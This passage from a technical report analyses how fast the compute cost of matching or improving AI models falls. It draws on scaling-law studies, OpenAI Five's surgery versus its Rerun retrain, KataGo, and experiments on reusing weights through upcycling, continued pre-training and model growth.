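| Statistical model, 2012–2023, pre-training only | 3 times | 1.5–64 |
| Slope from Llama models, most capable models | 6 times | 1–50 |
| Slope from Llama models, most efficient methods | 9 times | 3–40 |
| Regression on compute and release date | 20 times | 7–40 |
| Cheapest models, scale of Ho and colleagues | 10 times | 2–400 |
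| Cheapest models, Intelligence Index | 16 times | 2–30,000 |

Unlike the others, the intervals in the last two rows are just the lowest and highest results across capability levels.

Epoch AI also compares two OpenAI models trained with about the same compute, GPT-3 from 2020 and gpt-oss-20b from 2025. The newer model scores far higher on MMLU, the set of exam questions. Epoch AI uses the relationship between compute and MMLU scores among OpenAI's other models to estimate roughly how much more compute GPT-3 would have needed to match that score. The result implies that the compute needed for a given score fell by a factor of 2 to 5 each year. For all training, the best guess of Anson Ho, who wrote the article, is a factor of 10 each year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50.

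Most central estimates of g fall between 3 and 20. Post-training is a problem for all of them, because developers publish little about how much compute it takes. Scher's data mostly omit this compute. The omission mattered little when post-training was a small share of the total, but a new model that used a lot of RL will appear to have taken less compute than it did, and g will look higher than it is.

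### Gains that grow with scale

A g of 10 would mean a millionfold gain in six years. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, and Ho finds it hard to see a millionfold difference in their designs. Gundlach and colleagues tried to identify the sources of the gains by undoing the changes one at a time.

They started with a small transformer, the type of network behind nearly all current language models. In each experiment they replaced one modern component with an older one, such as the way the network represents word order or the procedure that updates the weights, and measured how many times as much compute the model needed to reach the same loss. This multiple is the newer component's compute-equivalent gain. Most components had a gain well below 2.

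The gains didn't multiply when combined, either. Based on the separate experiments, going from an LSTM, the older network type that transformers replaced, to the modern transformer should have saved a factor of 21.7, but the researchers measured 7.9. Including generous estimates from other work for better datasets, better ways of splitting text into tokens, and mixture-of-experts models (which use only part of the network for each token) still gave a factor of less than 100, far below 22,000.

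They then trained LSTMs and transformers of many sizes and fitted a scaling law to each:

transformer: L − 1.9 = 86.2 × C^(−0.093)

LSTM: L − 1.9 = 39.7 × C^(−0.067)

The transformer has the larger exponent, so its advantage grows with the budget. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a loss 3.4 above the floor of 1.9, and 29 times as much to reach a loss 2.5 above it. Setting the two formulas equal shows that every tenfold increase in the transformer's budget multiplies its advantage by about 2.4. A transformer with its post-2017 components removed had an exponent of 0.089, almost the same as the modern transformer's, so those components help a small developer about as much as a large one.

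The researchers extrapolated to 1.3×10^22 FLOP, their figure for a typical budget of notable models in 2023. At that scale they estimated a total gain of 3,360 since 2012:

- Replacing LSTMs with early transformers gave a factor of 352.
- Dividing compute between size and data as Hoffmann's team recommended, instead of as Kaplan's team had, gave 3.7.
- All the improvements that don't depend on scale gave 2.6.

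The transformer and the new division of compute together account for 88% of the total, measured on a logarithmic scale because the factors multiply. This suggests that much of the seemingly steady progress came from these two discoveries, whose benefit grew as budgets rose.

This is a long extrapolation, since the largest transformers in these experiments had 29 million parameters and the budgets were tens of thousands of times smaller than 1.3×10^22 FLOP. If the gap between the two exponents is 25% smaller or larger, the total gain ranges from 485 to 35,860, even when the curves still pass through the measured losses at 10^16 FLOP. The factor of 3.7 also uses Hoffmann's published exponents rather than the corrected ones. The two large changes still account for most of the gain in all these tests.

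The share may be too low, because the researchers treated mixture-of-experts models as a fixed gain of 2. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites one paper that estimates a gain of 7 at 10^22 FLOP and another that estimates 20 at 10^20, and in both the gain grows with compute. Forethought also estimates how fast methods would have improved without larger budgets, using figures from an earlier version of the Gundlach paper. If compute had stayed at 10^18 FLOP from 2017 to 2025, the total gain would have been 155 instead of 21,400, or about 1.9 times a year instead of 3.5. Most of that smaller gain comes from the transformer, which was a one-time improvement.

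### Why the starting point matters

Scale dependence makes g hard to carry over from one period to another. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of mixture-of-experts models with ever larger budgets, and find that the growth in efficiency depends on the baseline. It is 63% a year relative to LSTMs but zero relative to ordinary transformers, because the models are always twice as efficient as ordinary transformers.

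Switching from Kaplan's recommendations to Hoffmann's also saves more compute at larger scales. By the researchers' formula, it reduces the compute needed by a factor of 3.7 at 1.3×10^22 FLOP and about 130 at 10^26 FLOP. No developer today would save a factor of 130, because nobody would follow Kaplan's recommendations at that scale.

A newcomer who wants to match a current model has to find savings relative to current methods. An average that starts in 2012 is little help in predicting how large those savings will be. Estimates that track actual models from 2023 onwards are noisy, but they are more useful for this purpose.

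Scale dependence also affects the comparison between matching and improving, because a method that saves more at larger budgets lowers r. According to the fitted exponents, cutting the reducible loss by 5% takes 2.2 times the compute with an LSTM but 1.7 times with a transformer. Improving can only take less compute than matching when r is below 2, so this 5% cut could meet that condition with a transformer but not with an LSTM.

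This helps only after the change, though. A developer switching from LSTMs to transformers couldn't load its old weights into the new network, so its φ for that step would have been close to 0. Larger steps also still take much more compute. A 10% cut takes 4.8 times the compute with an LSTM and 3.1 times with a transformer. Both figures are well above the 1.8 to 2 times implied by Hoffmann's data, probably in part because the exponent depends on the training text and how developers split it into tokens.

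Leaders also benefit more from better methods than followers with small budgets do. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that, at 10^16 FLOP, methods may have improved only about 20-fold since 2012. So the cost of matching a small old model may have fallen much less than a g of 3 or more would imply, while the cost of matching a large one fell faster.

### Better data and the cost of matching GPT-2

Millidge argues in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) that most of the measured gain came from better training data. Developers used to train on barely filtered web pages and now train on heavily processed text, much of it generated by other models. Millidge also sees signs that algorithms have recently begun to contribute more, including reinforcement learning that works and larger changes to network design at companies such as DeepSeek and Google.

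Patel and Han's *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (2026) tests this, starting from OpenAI's GPT-2. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they picked a published model recipe and a public text dataset. The first pair was GPT-2's recipe and OpenWebText, about 9 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had recommended. The last was OLMo-2's recipe and UltraFineWeb, a far larger dataset filtered by a program that predicts which pages will make a model better. They trained models from scratch on combinations of recipe and dataset, using 10^17 to 10^19 FLOP per model, and scored them on ten fairly easy benchmarks.

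At 10^19 FLOP, the newer data alone cut the compute needed for a given score by a factor of 12, and the newer recipe alone cut it by a factor of 3.7. Together they cut it by a factor of 1.57 per year, or 15 over the six years, which is well below the product of the two separate factors, 44.

A model that took 10^19 FLOP to train with GPT-2's recipe and data can be matched with about 6.7×10^17 FLOP using 2025 methods. On an H100 at 25% utilisation and $2 an hour, this cuts the training time from 11 hours to 45 minutes and the cost from $22 to $1.50. These runs are much smaller than a full reproduction of GPT-2, but they hold the benchmarks, hardware and tokenizer constant, which comparisons of released models can't do.

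If the saving had been 3-fold each year, it would have reached about 730-fold over six years instead of 15-fold. Patel and Han give several reasons for the difference. Their runs are too small to benefit much from methods that help mainly at large scale, they used the same tokenizer for every recipe, and their benchmarks consist mostly of multiple-choice questions. Different data would improve scores on a test of coding or problem-solving, and the gain there might be much larger. They also left out synthetic data and text written by paid experts, which developers now use heavily.

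Data gains may behave differently from architectural gains as budgets rise. Patel and Han suspect that filtering matters most for small models, which have little capacity to spare for bad text. A large model needs so many tokens that strict filtering would mean training it on the same pages dozens of times. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, which Forethought cites, reports that filtering helps less as compute grows and that with enough compute it's best not to filter at all. A saving that is larger at the lower level than at the higher one raises r. So better filtering reduces the cost of matching an existing model more than the cost of improving on it, while better architecture does the reverse.

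Better data also costs money, which a FLOP count doesn't include. Epoch AI reports that Surge AI, which sells training data, had revenue of over $1 billion as of August 2025, and that OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions on data. A newcomer can download UltraFineWeb for free, but not the data that OpenAI and Anthropic commission. If purchased data accounts for part of the fall in compute, the full cost of matching a frontier model falls more slowly than g.

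### The price of compute

If the price of a FLOP also falls by a factor of h each year, the dollar cost of matching a fixed capability falls by a factor of g × h each year.

Gundlach and colleagues note that Moore's law (the long-run trend towards denser and cheaper chips) would give a 32-fold gain over ten years, or 1.4-fold a year. The composite rental price of an H100 fell at about the same rate between late 2023 and March 2026. In the GPT-2 example, six years of falling chip prices at this rate would cut the cost 8-fold. Together with the 15-fold fall in compute, that would make training 120 times cheaper, a fall of 2.2-fold a year.

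Starting from the earlier estimate of $225 million for the 10^26 FLOP model, an h of 1.4 would give these match costs:

| Catch-up rate g | FLOP needed after one year | Cost after one year | Cost after two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3.3×10^25 | $54 million | $13 million |
| 6 | 1.7×10^25 | $27 million | $3.2 million |
| 20 | 5×10^24 | $8 million | $0.3 million |

The first year's costs differ by a factor of 7 and the second year's by a factor of 44, so uncertainty about g soon matters more than any uncertainty about chip prices. The last figure in the table also assumes that developers can find a further 20-fold saving each year, which no study has shown for a single model over two years. All of these figures cover only the final training run.

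Hardware prices don't always fall, either. Contract rents for an H100 rose by about 40% between October 2025 and April 2026. If g is 3, six months of better methods cuts the compute needed by 42%. A newcomer who waited those six months and rented H100s at the new price would have saved only about 19%.

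## What happened when one system was trained both ways?

Most estimates of how fast the cost of matching an existing model falls compare models from different developers. In 2018 and 2019, OpenAI trained the same game-playing system both ways, which allows an unusually direct comparison, although the systems are now old. It improved an agent called OpenAI Five for ten months without restarting from random weights, then used what the company had learned to train a second agent, Rerun, from scratch. Rerun needed about a fifth of the compute and won over 98% of its games against OpenAI Five.

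The game was Dota 2, in which two teams of five heroes try to destroy each other's base. A game lasts around 45 minutes, and the agent, OpenAI Five, makes about 20,000 decisions in that time. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2021) reports that the agent learned by self-play, a form of RL in which it plays against its current self (80% of games) and older versions of itself (20%). In April 2019 OpenAI Five beat OG, the reigning world champions, two games to none.

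### Why OpenAI kept training the same agent

While the agent was learning Dota 2, the game's publisher, Valve, released new versions with new items and abilities. OpenAI's team also added heroes, gave the agent more information about the game, and altered the network and the training procedure. The shape of the network or the rules of the game changed roughly every two weeks, and a full training run took longer than that. For example, the team moved the agent to version 7.21 of the game eight days before the match against OG, which left far too little time to retrain from scratch.

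Another, simpler reason, according to OpenAI (2019), was that most of the project's compute was already going into one model by August 2018, when OpenAI Five lost both its matches at The International, a tournament. The only way to use more compute was to train that model for longer. The version that beat OG was trained with eight times as much compute as the August version and won 99.9% of games against it. The test used a newer version of the game than the August agent had trained on, which favoured the later agent.

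OpenAI put the total at 800 petaflop/s-days (one petaflop/s-day is 10^15 operations a second for a day, or 8.64×10^19 FLOP). The August version must therefore have used about 100, and improving on it took about 700 more.

### How surgery carries the weights over

The team called its method "surgery". After each change, the team built a new network that played as well as the old one, even if the two had different shapes, and continued training the new network.

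Suppose one layer of the network turns its inputs x into y = W₁x, and the next layer turns y into z = W₂y. (The real layers also add constants.) To widen the first layer, the team added rows of random numbers, R, to W₁ and columns of zeros to W₂:

new first layer: (y, Rx)

new second layer: W₂y + 0 × Rx = z

The new units have no effect on the second layer at first, so the agent plays exactly as before. Training then changes the zeros wherever a new unit is useful. The random numbers are necessary because identical units would receive identical adjustments and stay identical. The team added new inputs, such as a timer for when certain creatures appear, in much the same way, starting their weights at zero and letting training adjust them.

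Some changes couldn't preserve the model's behavior exactly. The core of OpenAI Five was an LSTM, which feeds its own output back into itself, so adding units with random weights changes how the model behaves. When the team doubled the LSTM from 2,048 to 4,096 units, the model grew from 44 million to 157 million parameters. The team gave the new weights random values that were as large as possible without noticeably weakening the agent, which meant keeping them small.

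The team had to introduce changes to the game itself gradually. It raised the share of training games with the new rule or action from 0% to 100%, and lowered it again if the agent got worse. The team had learned to do this from buyback, an action that returns a dead hero to the game for a price. When the agent first got control of buyback all at once, it used the action badly, and the rest of its strategy began adapting to games in which everyone used buyback badly.

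The team performed more than twenty successful surgeries over the ten months, and many other attempts failed. It also had no good way to remove anything from the network, so obsolete inputs stayed in place, fixed at constant values.

### Rerun

After OpenAI Five beat OG, the team trained Rerun from random weights to find out how much surgery had saved. Rerun used the final version of the game, the final network and a simplified training schedule.

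| | OpenAI Five | Rerun |
|---|---|---|
| Surgeries | More than 20 | None |
| Compute, petaflop/s-days | 770 ± 50 | 150 ± 5 |
| Compute, FLOP | 6.7×10^22 | 1.3×10^22 |
| Time | 10 months | 2 months |
| Result | Beat the world champions | Beat OpenAI Five in over 98% of games |

The paper gives two end dates for Rerun. In the main text, the run goes from 18 May to 12 June 2019, which is 25 days rather than two months. In an appendix, it ends on 12 July, after 55 days. The July date is almost certainly right, because the training schedule includes a change on day 42.

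Allowing for the stated margins of error, Rerun used between 18% and 22% of OpenAI Five's compute. These figures cover only the computation that adjusts the weights, which was about 30% of what the team spent on running the system. Most of the rest went on playing the games. Berner and colleagues also advise taking the OpenAI Five figure "with a large grain of salt", because it leaves out everything they did before they last chose to start afresh.

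The match cost of OpenAI Five was therefore at most 150 petaflop/s-days by mid-2019, and probably less, since Rerun had clearly overtaken it by the end. How much less depends on how big a lead Rerun's 98% win rate represents. The team rated its agents on a scale where a random player scores 0 and a lead of 8.3 points means winning about 80% of games. If performance varies from game to game as such ratings usually assume, a 98% win rate corresponds to a lead of about 20 points. Rerun was rated 258 on day 42, having gained 13 points in the previous nine days. At that pace, gaining 20 points takes two weeks, which would put the step ratio r from OpenAI Five to Rerun at only about 1.3.

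This is a crude estimate, but it makes the result more surprising. With r = 1.3, a holder who inherits everything should be able to improve the model for less than a third of the match cost. Starting from OpenAI Five's weights apparently did not produce this saving. Berner and colleagues report that the continued agent levelled off below the skill Rerun reached. Rerun was still improving when they stopped it, before they had made all the planned changes to its training schedule.

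The team doesn't know why OpenAI Five levelled off, and it is hard to tell with only one run of each kind. While investigating a failed surgery, a team member found that setting 128 of OpenAI Five's parameters to zero made it win about 55% of games against the unaltered version. Those parameters were left over from an abandoned experiment, and surgery couldn't remove them. The optimiser had not found this improvement in ten months of training. The team had also tried many training settings on the main agent because it lacked the resources for separate tests, and it made some frantic changes to the learning rate just before The International.

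Long training can itself make an agent worse. In *Reincarnating Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues kept training an agent that controls a simulated running humanoid, and its performance fell after 15 million steps. They suggest that some networks lose the ability to learn when trained for too long. Their agent used a different kind of RL from OpenAI Five, so this is only a possible explanation for OpenAI Five's results.

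The same researchers also found that reuse can work well. On a set of ten Atari games, they took an older agent, lowered its learning rate and switched to a better optimiser. With 20 million more frames of play, it matched an agent trained from scratch for 400 million. They then used the improved agent to teach a larger network with a different design, which surgery can't do. Throughout 50 million frames of training, the larger network stayed ahead of an identical one started from scratch, which needed another 50 million to catch up. The humanoid's lead from reuse disappeared after about 10 million steps. In each case, the old agent gave a head start, but the fresh one could catch up with enough training. Starting from scratch wins beyond a certain amount of new training, called the crossover budget, and OpenAI seems to have passed it.

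### Why surgery was still worth it

Rerun took 620 petaflop/s-days less compute to train than OpenAI Five, but OpenAI couldn't have trained Rerun in June 2018. Valve hadn't released the final version of the game, and the team hadn't worked out which inputs, network and settings to use. Much of OpenAI Five's compute went into working those out, as research compute does at the AI companies that Denain and Wu studied.

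The realistic alternative was to start again after each major change. Berner and colleagues estimate that twenty restarts of two months each would have taken 40 months instead of 10. If each had used as much compute as Rerun, the total would have been 3,000 petaflop/s-days, about four times what OpenAI Five used. The researchers call their estimate naive, since in practice they would have made fewer changes. Early restarts would only have had to match a weaker agent, which would have reduced the training needed, but the methods were worse then, which would have increased it.

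OpenAI Five used about five times as much compute as Rerun and took five times as long to train. Surgery therefore saved money and time if the team would otherwise have trained from scratch more than about five times, which could easily have happened with a change every two weeks.

Continuing to train the same agent took less compute while OpenAI was still finding out what worked. Once it knew, starting again took less compute and produced a better agent. Surgery also meant the team always had a strong agent to test ideas on. Some items and tactics matter only in skilled play, so the team could not have learned about them from a half-trained agent.

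A newcomer could have trained a model at Rerun's cost only with OpenAI's knowledge, and even that didn't guarantee a smooth run. When the team trained from scratch with every item available, the agents began to get worse because of one item, the Divine Rapier. A hero who dies carrying this valuable item drops it, and the enemy can pick it up. The team suspects that this made the rewards too erratic to learn from. OpenAI Five had coped with the Rapier, but the item was added only after months of training. With the Rapier banned, the new agent continued to improve.

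The compute needed to match an existing model from scratch also depends on how quickly the developer wants to finish. Rerun processed eight times as much data per training step as the team's small test runs, but this made early learning only about 2.5 times faster. If that ratio held for a whole run, a developer willing to wait five months instead of two could have reached the same level with about a third of the compute.

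Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, count Rerun as a fivefold gain in efficiency over two months, which would be a catch-up rate of more than 15,000-fold a year. They warn against comparing this gain with their figures for image recognition and translation, because it comes from one group over a short period. The figure also compares Rerun with an agent that had spent months on old versions of the game and on experiments that the team later reversed, so it doesn't show that an already efficient method became five times better.

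### KataGo

Matching can take just as little compute when a newcomer does it. Facebook's Go program ELF OpenGo, a replication of DeepMind's AlphaZero, took 2,000 V100 GPUs about two weeks to train, or 74 GPU-years. Wu (2019), in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, trained a program called KataGo from random play on about 27 V100s in 19 days, or 1.4 GPU-years. KataGo then won 239 of 400 games against ELF OpenGo with the same amount of search per move, and 254 of 400 in a match with equal thinking time. It had matched ELF OpenGo with about one-fiftieth of the training compute.

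To find out where the saving came from, Wu removed KataGo's improvements one at a time in two-day training runs:

| Improvement | Extra training needed without it |
|---|---|
| Predicting the score and who will own each point on the board | 1.65 times |
| Letting the network take in the whole board at once | 1.60 times |
| Go-specific inputs and shortcuts | 1.55 times |
| Searching deeply on only some moves, so as to play more games | 1.37 times |
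| Predicting the opponent's reply | 1.30 times |
| Exploring unusual moves without learning to play the bad ones | 1.25 times |

Multiplied together, these come to 9.1, which leaves a factor of more than five unexplained. Wu thinks 9.1 is too low, because several of the improvements were still becoming more valuable when the short runs ended. Differences in engineering probably account for some of the rest. KataGo also started with a small network and switched to larger ones after 0.75, 1.75 and 7.5 days. By Wu's measure, running the smallest network takes about 4% as much compute as running the largest. Each larger network trained on games the smaller ones had already played, so even this from-scratch run reused its own earlier work.

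KataGo's developers later trained it well beyond ELF OpenGo's strength. The original run took 513 GPU-days. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) puts the training of the latest networks at the equivalent of over 15,000 GPU-days, at least 29 times as much. Here r was large, and improving took far more compute than matching, as the cost model predicts. OpenAI compared its fresh run with further training of the old program, but nobody did that for KataGo, so we can't tell from KataGo how much compute ELF OpenGo's weights might have saved.

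### How far this applies to language models

OpenAI Five used about 1/1,500 of the compute in the 10^26 FLOP example, so it was practical for OpenAI to train Rerun just to check its methods. A language-model developer would hesitate to repeat a frontier run for the same purpose. A newcomer to language models also has to collect or buy trillions of tokens of text, whereas a newcomer to a game gets its training data by playing.

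Most of OpenAI's surgeries dealt with new inputs or a new version of the game. Language models face fewer such changes because their input remains text, so a developer who continues training one may avoid much of the disruption that OpenAI Five went through. Changes in size and design still cause problems, and researchers have developed ways to grow larger language models from smaller ones.

The size of the savings is even less likely to carry over. *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026) takes KataGo as its closest practical model but cautions that how useful such methods are depends on the game. Methods that save compute in Go may not save it in chess, let alone in language models.

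RL is the part of language-model training most like these experiments, since developers can change the tasks and scoring as they go. But OpenAI Five had no pre-training, so OpenAI could discard its weights and lose only what RL had taught it. A developer who wants to redo a language model's RL can go back to the checkpoint from before RL began and keep all of the pre-training.

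## How much of an existing model's training can a better model inherit?

A developer who redoes a language model's RL can keep its pre-training. To improve the pre-training itself, the developer has to build on the old weights or discard them. Experiments on small language models suggest that the inherited fraction φ is much lower in practice than in the scaling-law formula's ideal case, where doubling the data of a well-proportioned model gave 0.91. In the example below, φ is about 0.3 for a modest improvement and reaches zero once the new training takes about as much compute as the old model did.

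### Three ways to build on old weights

The simplest method is continued pre-training, which keeps the network's architecture and trains it on more data. The new data are usually different from the old, for example code or mathematics after general web text. A model trained only on new material tends to lose abilities it had, so developers often mix in some of the old data, a practice called replay. If a quarter of the tokens are old, a quarter of the new compute goes to preserving those abilities.

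A second method, model growth, enlarges the network. OpenAI's surgery on its Dota agent was one example. A developer can widen a layer by copying each of its units and halving the weights that lead out of them. If a unit with output y fed the next layer through a weight w, the two copies together contribute

(w/2)y + (w/2)y = wy

so the larger network computes exactly what the smaller one did. Developers can also add depth by stacking, which means running the data through all the layers and then through a second copy of them. Stacking doesn't preserve the function, since applying the same layers twice gives a different result from applying them once. The loss jumps at first, but the larger network usually recovers quickly.

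The third method, upcycling, turns an ordinary dense model, which uses all its weights for every token, into a mixture-of-experts model (MoE). This increases the model's capacity much more than its compute per token.

### How an upcycled model starts out unchanged

Each layer of a transformer has two main parts. The attention part moves information between tokens, and the feed-forward part then processes each token separately. An MoE has several feed-forward parts per layer, called experts, and a small network called a router that chooses which experts process each token.

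Liew, Kato and Takase (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Upcycling Mixture-of-Experts Language Models*, upcycled most of their models as follows:

1. Copy the dense model's feed-forward part eight times in each layer, to make eight identical experts.
2. Copy all the other weights once, without changes.
3. Add a router with random weights to each layer.

When a token x arrives, the router gives each expert a score and keeps the two with the highest scores. It converts those two scores into weights g₁ and g₂ that add up to 1. The layer's output is then

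g₁E₁(x) + g₂E₂(x)

where E₁(x) and E₂(x) are the outputs of the two chosen experts. At the start, every expert is a copy of the old feed-forward part F, so this equals

(g₁ + g₂)F(x) = F(x)

If the random router chooses the third and seventh experts with weights of 0.7 and 0.3, the output is 0.7F(x) + 0.3F(x) = F(x). The router's choices make no difference yet, so the new model predicts text exactly as well as the old one.

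Training then makes the experts different. The router sends them different tokens, so they receive different adjustments and begin to specialise.

In these models, a layer's attention part has 4 units of weights and its feed-forward part has 12, for a total of 16 in a dense layer. An MoE layer with eight experts, two of which are used per token, computes with 4 + 2 × 12 = 28 units, or 1.75 times as many as a dense layer, and stores 4 + 8 × 12 = 100, or 6.25 times as many. Upcycling a dense model with 1.1 billion parameters therefore gives an MoE with 6.8 billion, of which each token uses 1.9 billion. The researchers call this an 8x1B model.

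### When training an MoE from scratch wins

Liew and colleagues, who work at the Japanese company SB Intuitions, trained dense models with 15 million to 1 billion parameters, upcycled them at different stages of training, and also trained MoEs of the same shapes from random weights. They found that the loss of an upcycled model followed

L = 16.3 × D₁^(−0.043) × D₂^(−0.085 + 0.0008 ln D₁) + 8.53/N^0.112 + 0.165

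Here D₁ is the number of tokens in the dense model's training, D₂ is the number of tokens after upcycling, and N is the number of parameters in the dense model. For an MoE trained from scratch on D tokens, they found

L = 32.0/D^0.161 + 7.05/N^0.080 + 0.165

with N again the size of the dense model of the same shape.

Unusually, the exponent on D₂ depends on D₁. More training before upcycling lowers the MoE's starting loss but makes the loss fall more slowly afterward. If the dense model was trained on 74 billion tokens, the exponent is 0.065, so doubling D₂ cuts the part of the loss that depends on data by 4%. Doubling the data for an MoE trained from scratch cuts that part by 11%, so a fresh model eventually catches up despite starting far behind.

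The researchers summarise the crossover budget as a number of tokens, D*. If the dense model trains on D* tokens and the upcycled model then trains on another D*, an MoE trained from scratch on D* tokens reaches the same loss, so the compute spent on the dense model has saved nothing. For an 8x1B model, D* is only about 4 billion tokens.

The two formulas can also give φ for a better-trained model. Take a 1-billion-parameter dense model trained on 74 billion tokens, about the longest run in the study. The researchers' law for dense models gives it a loss of 2.25. A fresh 8x1B MoE reaches that loss after 14 billion tokens, which takes a third of the compute that the dense run took. That is the match cost C, since both the newcomer and the holder now know how to train an MoE. The holder upcycles the dense model and trains it further:

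| New tokens after upcycling | Tokens from scratch for the same loss | Step ratio r | Inherited fraction φ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 billion | 14.8 billion | 1.1 | 0.35 |
| 20 billion | 24.0 billion | 1.7 | 0.28 |
| 30 billion | 31.9 billion | 2.3 | 0.14 |
| 38 billion | 38 billion | 2.7 | 0 |

The last column is the difference between the first two, divided by 14 billion. In the second row, for example, the old weights save 4 billion of the 14 billion tokens needed to match the model. Improving the model takes fewer tokens than matching it only up to an r of about 1.3. The limit would be 2 if the holder had inherited everything.

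According to the fitted laws, an MoE trained from random weights would match the upcycled model's loss once each had trained on 38 billion new tokens. Because an MoE takes 1.75 times as much compute per token, training one on that many tokens takes about 0.9 times the compute of the dense run. Upcycling still improved on the original model over this range, raising its average on seven benchmarks from 50.0% to 52.9% after 37 billion new tokens.

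These values of φ are rough, because the law's typical error was 0.015 on upcycled runs left out of the fit. An error of that size in the second row could put φ anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.5. It would also move the crossover, because the two loss curves are close together near where they meet.

*Skywork-MoE* (Wei, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) offers an earlier, similar rule of thumb. The team trained a dense model with 0.3 billion parameters on 300 billion tokens and kept a checkpoint from the 100-billion mark. They made eight-expert MoEs from both the final model and the checkpoint, and compared them with an MoE trained from scratch. After 100 billion tokens of MoE training, the model trained from scratch had about the same loss as the one from the earlier checkpoint. After 300 billion, it beat every upcycled model. They concluded that developers should upcycle when the MoE's training budget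 is much smaller than the dense model's training cost, and start from scratch when the budget is at least twice that cost.

The factor of two marks a budget at which training from scratch was already clearly better, so the two methods must perform equally well at some smaller budget, as they do in the calculation above. The rule is based on one small model, and one of the comparisons was unfair. The first MoE made from the 300-billion-token checkpoint performed badly, which Wei and colleagues attribute to a learning rate that was too low.

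Other teams have reported very different savings. Liew and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Komatsuzaki and colleagues in which upcycling kept an advantage until the new training reached about 120% of the original cost, and later work by Muennighoff and colleagues in which a fresh model caught up before 100%. Liew and colleagues attribute the disagreement to differences in model size and in how long the dense models had trained. Their law supports this explanation. For a 1-billion-parameter model, it puts the crossover at 4 billion new tokens if the dense model was trained on 4 billion, but at 37 billion, only half the original number, if it was trained on 74 billion.

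### Crossovers for continued pre-training and stacking

Continued pre-training might save more when the network stays unchanged than when a dense model is converted into an MoE. In Longpre, Kudugunta and colleagues' *ATLAS* (2025), the researchers started with a multilingual model trained on 1 trillion tokens from about 420 languages. They continued its training on one language at a time and compared the results with models trained from random weights on that language alone.

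In the eight languages compared, using models of 2 billion parameters, the model that continued from the checkpoint was ahead at first. The model trained from scratch overtook it after 144 billion to 283 billion tokens, depending on the language. Continuing from the checkpoint is therefore better only for a developer whose budget covers fewer tokens than that.

This sets an upper limit on φ. Continuing from the checkpoint can't save more tokens than the fresh model would have used, and after the crossover it saves none. The saving is therefore less than 283 billion tokens, even in the language where the checkpoint stayed ahead longest. Matching the checkpoint in all its languages takes 1 trillion tokens, so φ is below 0.28, and below 0.14 in the language with the earliest crossover.

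A low φ is understandable here, because most of the old training was in other languages. English made up 5% of it and each of the other plotted languages about 1.4%, or 14 billion tokens. The checkpoint did well relative to the number of tokens it had seen in each language. To overtake it, a fresh model needed about three to six times as many tokens in English and at least ten times as many in each of the other languages. The experiment is therefore a better guide to turning a general model into a specialist than to improving it at everything.

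Longpre and colleagues also estimate that the compute at the crossover grows as N^1.65, where N is the number of parameters, so doubling the parameters raises the crossover in tokens by a factor of about 1.6. Their paper gives two different values for the constant in this formula, and only the smaller one matches the crossovers they measured. They don't explain why the models trained from scratch eventually do better.

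In a second study, *Reusing Overtrained Language Models Saturates Scaling*, Liew and Kato (2025) tested whether the pattern they had found in upcycling also holds for the other two methods. They did more than 450 runs with models of up to 1 billion parameters. They trained some dense models further on code or mathematics, and enlarged others by widening or stacking before training them on more of the same web text.

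The same kind of formula fitted all of them best. In every case, the longer the first stage had lasted, the more slowly the loss fell in the second. Formulas without this interaction had errors between 1.3 and 4.7 times as large. The effect was stronger for growth than for continued pre-training. In one test of growth, the researchers stacked a 0.5-billion-parameter model to make one with 1 billion parameters. Whatever the length of the first stage, the stacked model did better on small budgets than a 1-billion-parameter model trained from scratch, but the model trained from scratch eventually overtook it.

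Such experiments probably overstate φ for a developer who wants a better general model. Liew and Kato measured loss only on text like the second stage's training data. A model that continued training on code could therefore have become worse at everything else without affecting the result.

### Why growing a small model can still pay

Some teams have had much better results from growth. The *LongCat-Flash Technical Report* (2025) describes an MoE that uses about 27 billion of its 560 billion parameters for each token. Meituan's LongCat team first trained a 14-layer model on tens of billions of tokens, then stacked two copies to make a 28-layer model, which it trained on about 20 trillion tokens. The team reports that stacked models consistently did better than randomly initialised ones after an initial rise in loss, but the published comparison is for a smaller model that uses 6 billion parameters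 per token.

This seems to conflict with the crossovers above, since 20 trillion tokens is a very long second stage. But the first stage had less than 0.5% of the tokens, on a network half as deep, so it took less than 0.3% of the compute. Even if the larger model inherited all of that training, it would directly save almost no compute. If growth helped by more than that, it must have made the large network easier to train. The team suggests two reasons: training a small model quickly produces good starting values for the weights, and stacking may prevent the parameters from settling into a poor, uniform pattern.

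The team also found signs that training the small model too well makes the large one learn less from each token. It therefore recommends choosing carefully when to grow the model, which is consistent with what Liew and Kato found.

Bu (2025), in *Scaling depth capacity via zero/one-layer model expansion*, went much further. Instead of doubling the depth, Bu started with a model that had no transformer layers at all, or only one, and expanded it to as many as 60 layers. The small model trained for the first 80% of the steps, and the large one only for the last 20%. Since compute is proportional to the number of parameters at each step, the total relative to training the large model throughout is

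(0.8 × N_small + 0.2 × N_large) ÷ N_large

This comes to 22% for a small model with 0.15 billion parameters and a large one with 7 billion. The final loss was within 0.2% of the loss of a 7-billion-parameter model trained at full size throughout.

The large model inherited something useful from the small one, even though the loss jumped so sharply at the expansion that the small model's progress seemed lost. Bu checked this by training a large model from random weights for only 20% of the usual steps, and it did clearly worse. Bu also reports that methods which enlarge a model by a factor of two to four usually need 55–70% of the normal compute, so a saving of almost 80% is exceptional.

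In the cost model, φ can't exceed 1 by definition, but Bu's result would make it about 46. The small model took less than 2% of the compute of a full-size run and saved 78% of it. The result instead changes the cost of training from scratch. If the method works in general, a newcomer can use it as well as the holder of an existing model can, so both the match cost and the from-scratch cost of a better model fall.

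The same applies to LongCat-Flash. Both teams trained a small model as the planned first step of a larger run. A developer with a finished frontier model, by contrast, has already used most of the compute that the next model would need if r is small. We can't estimate how much of that compute the next model could inherit from the savings achieved by growing a barely trained network.

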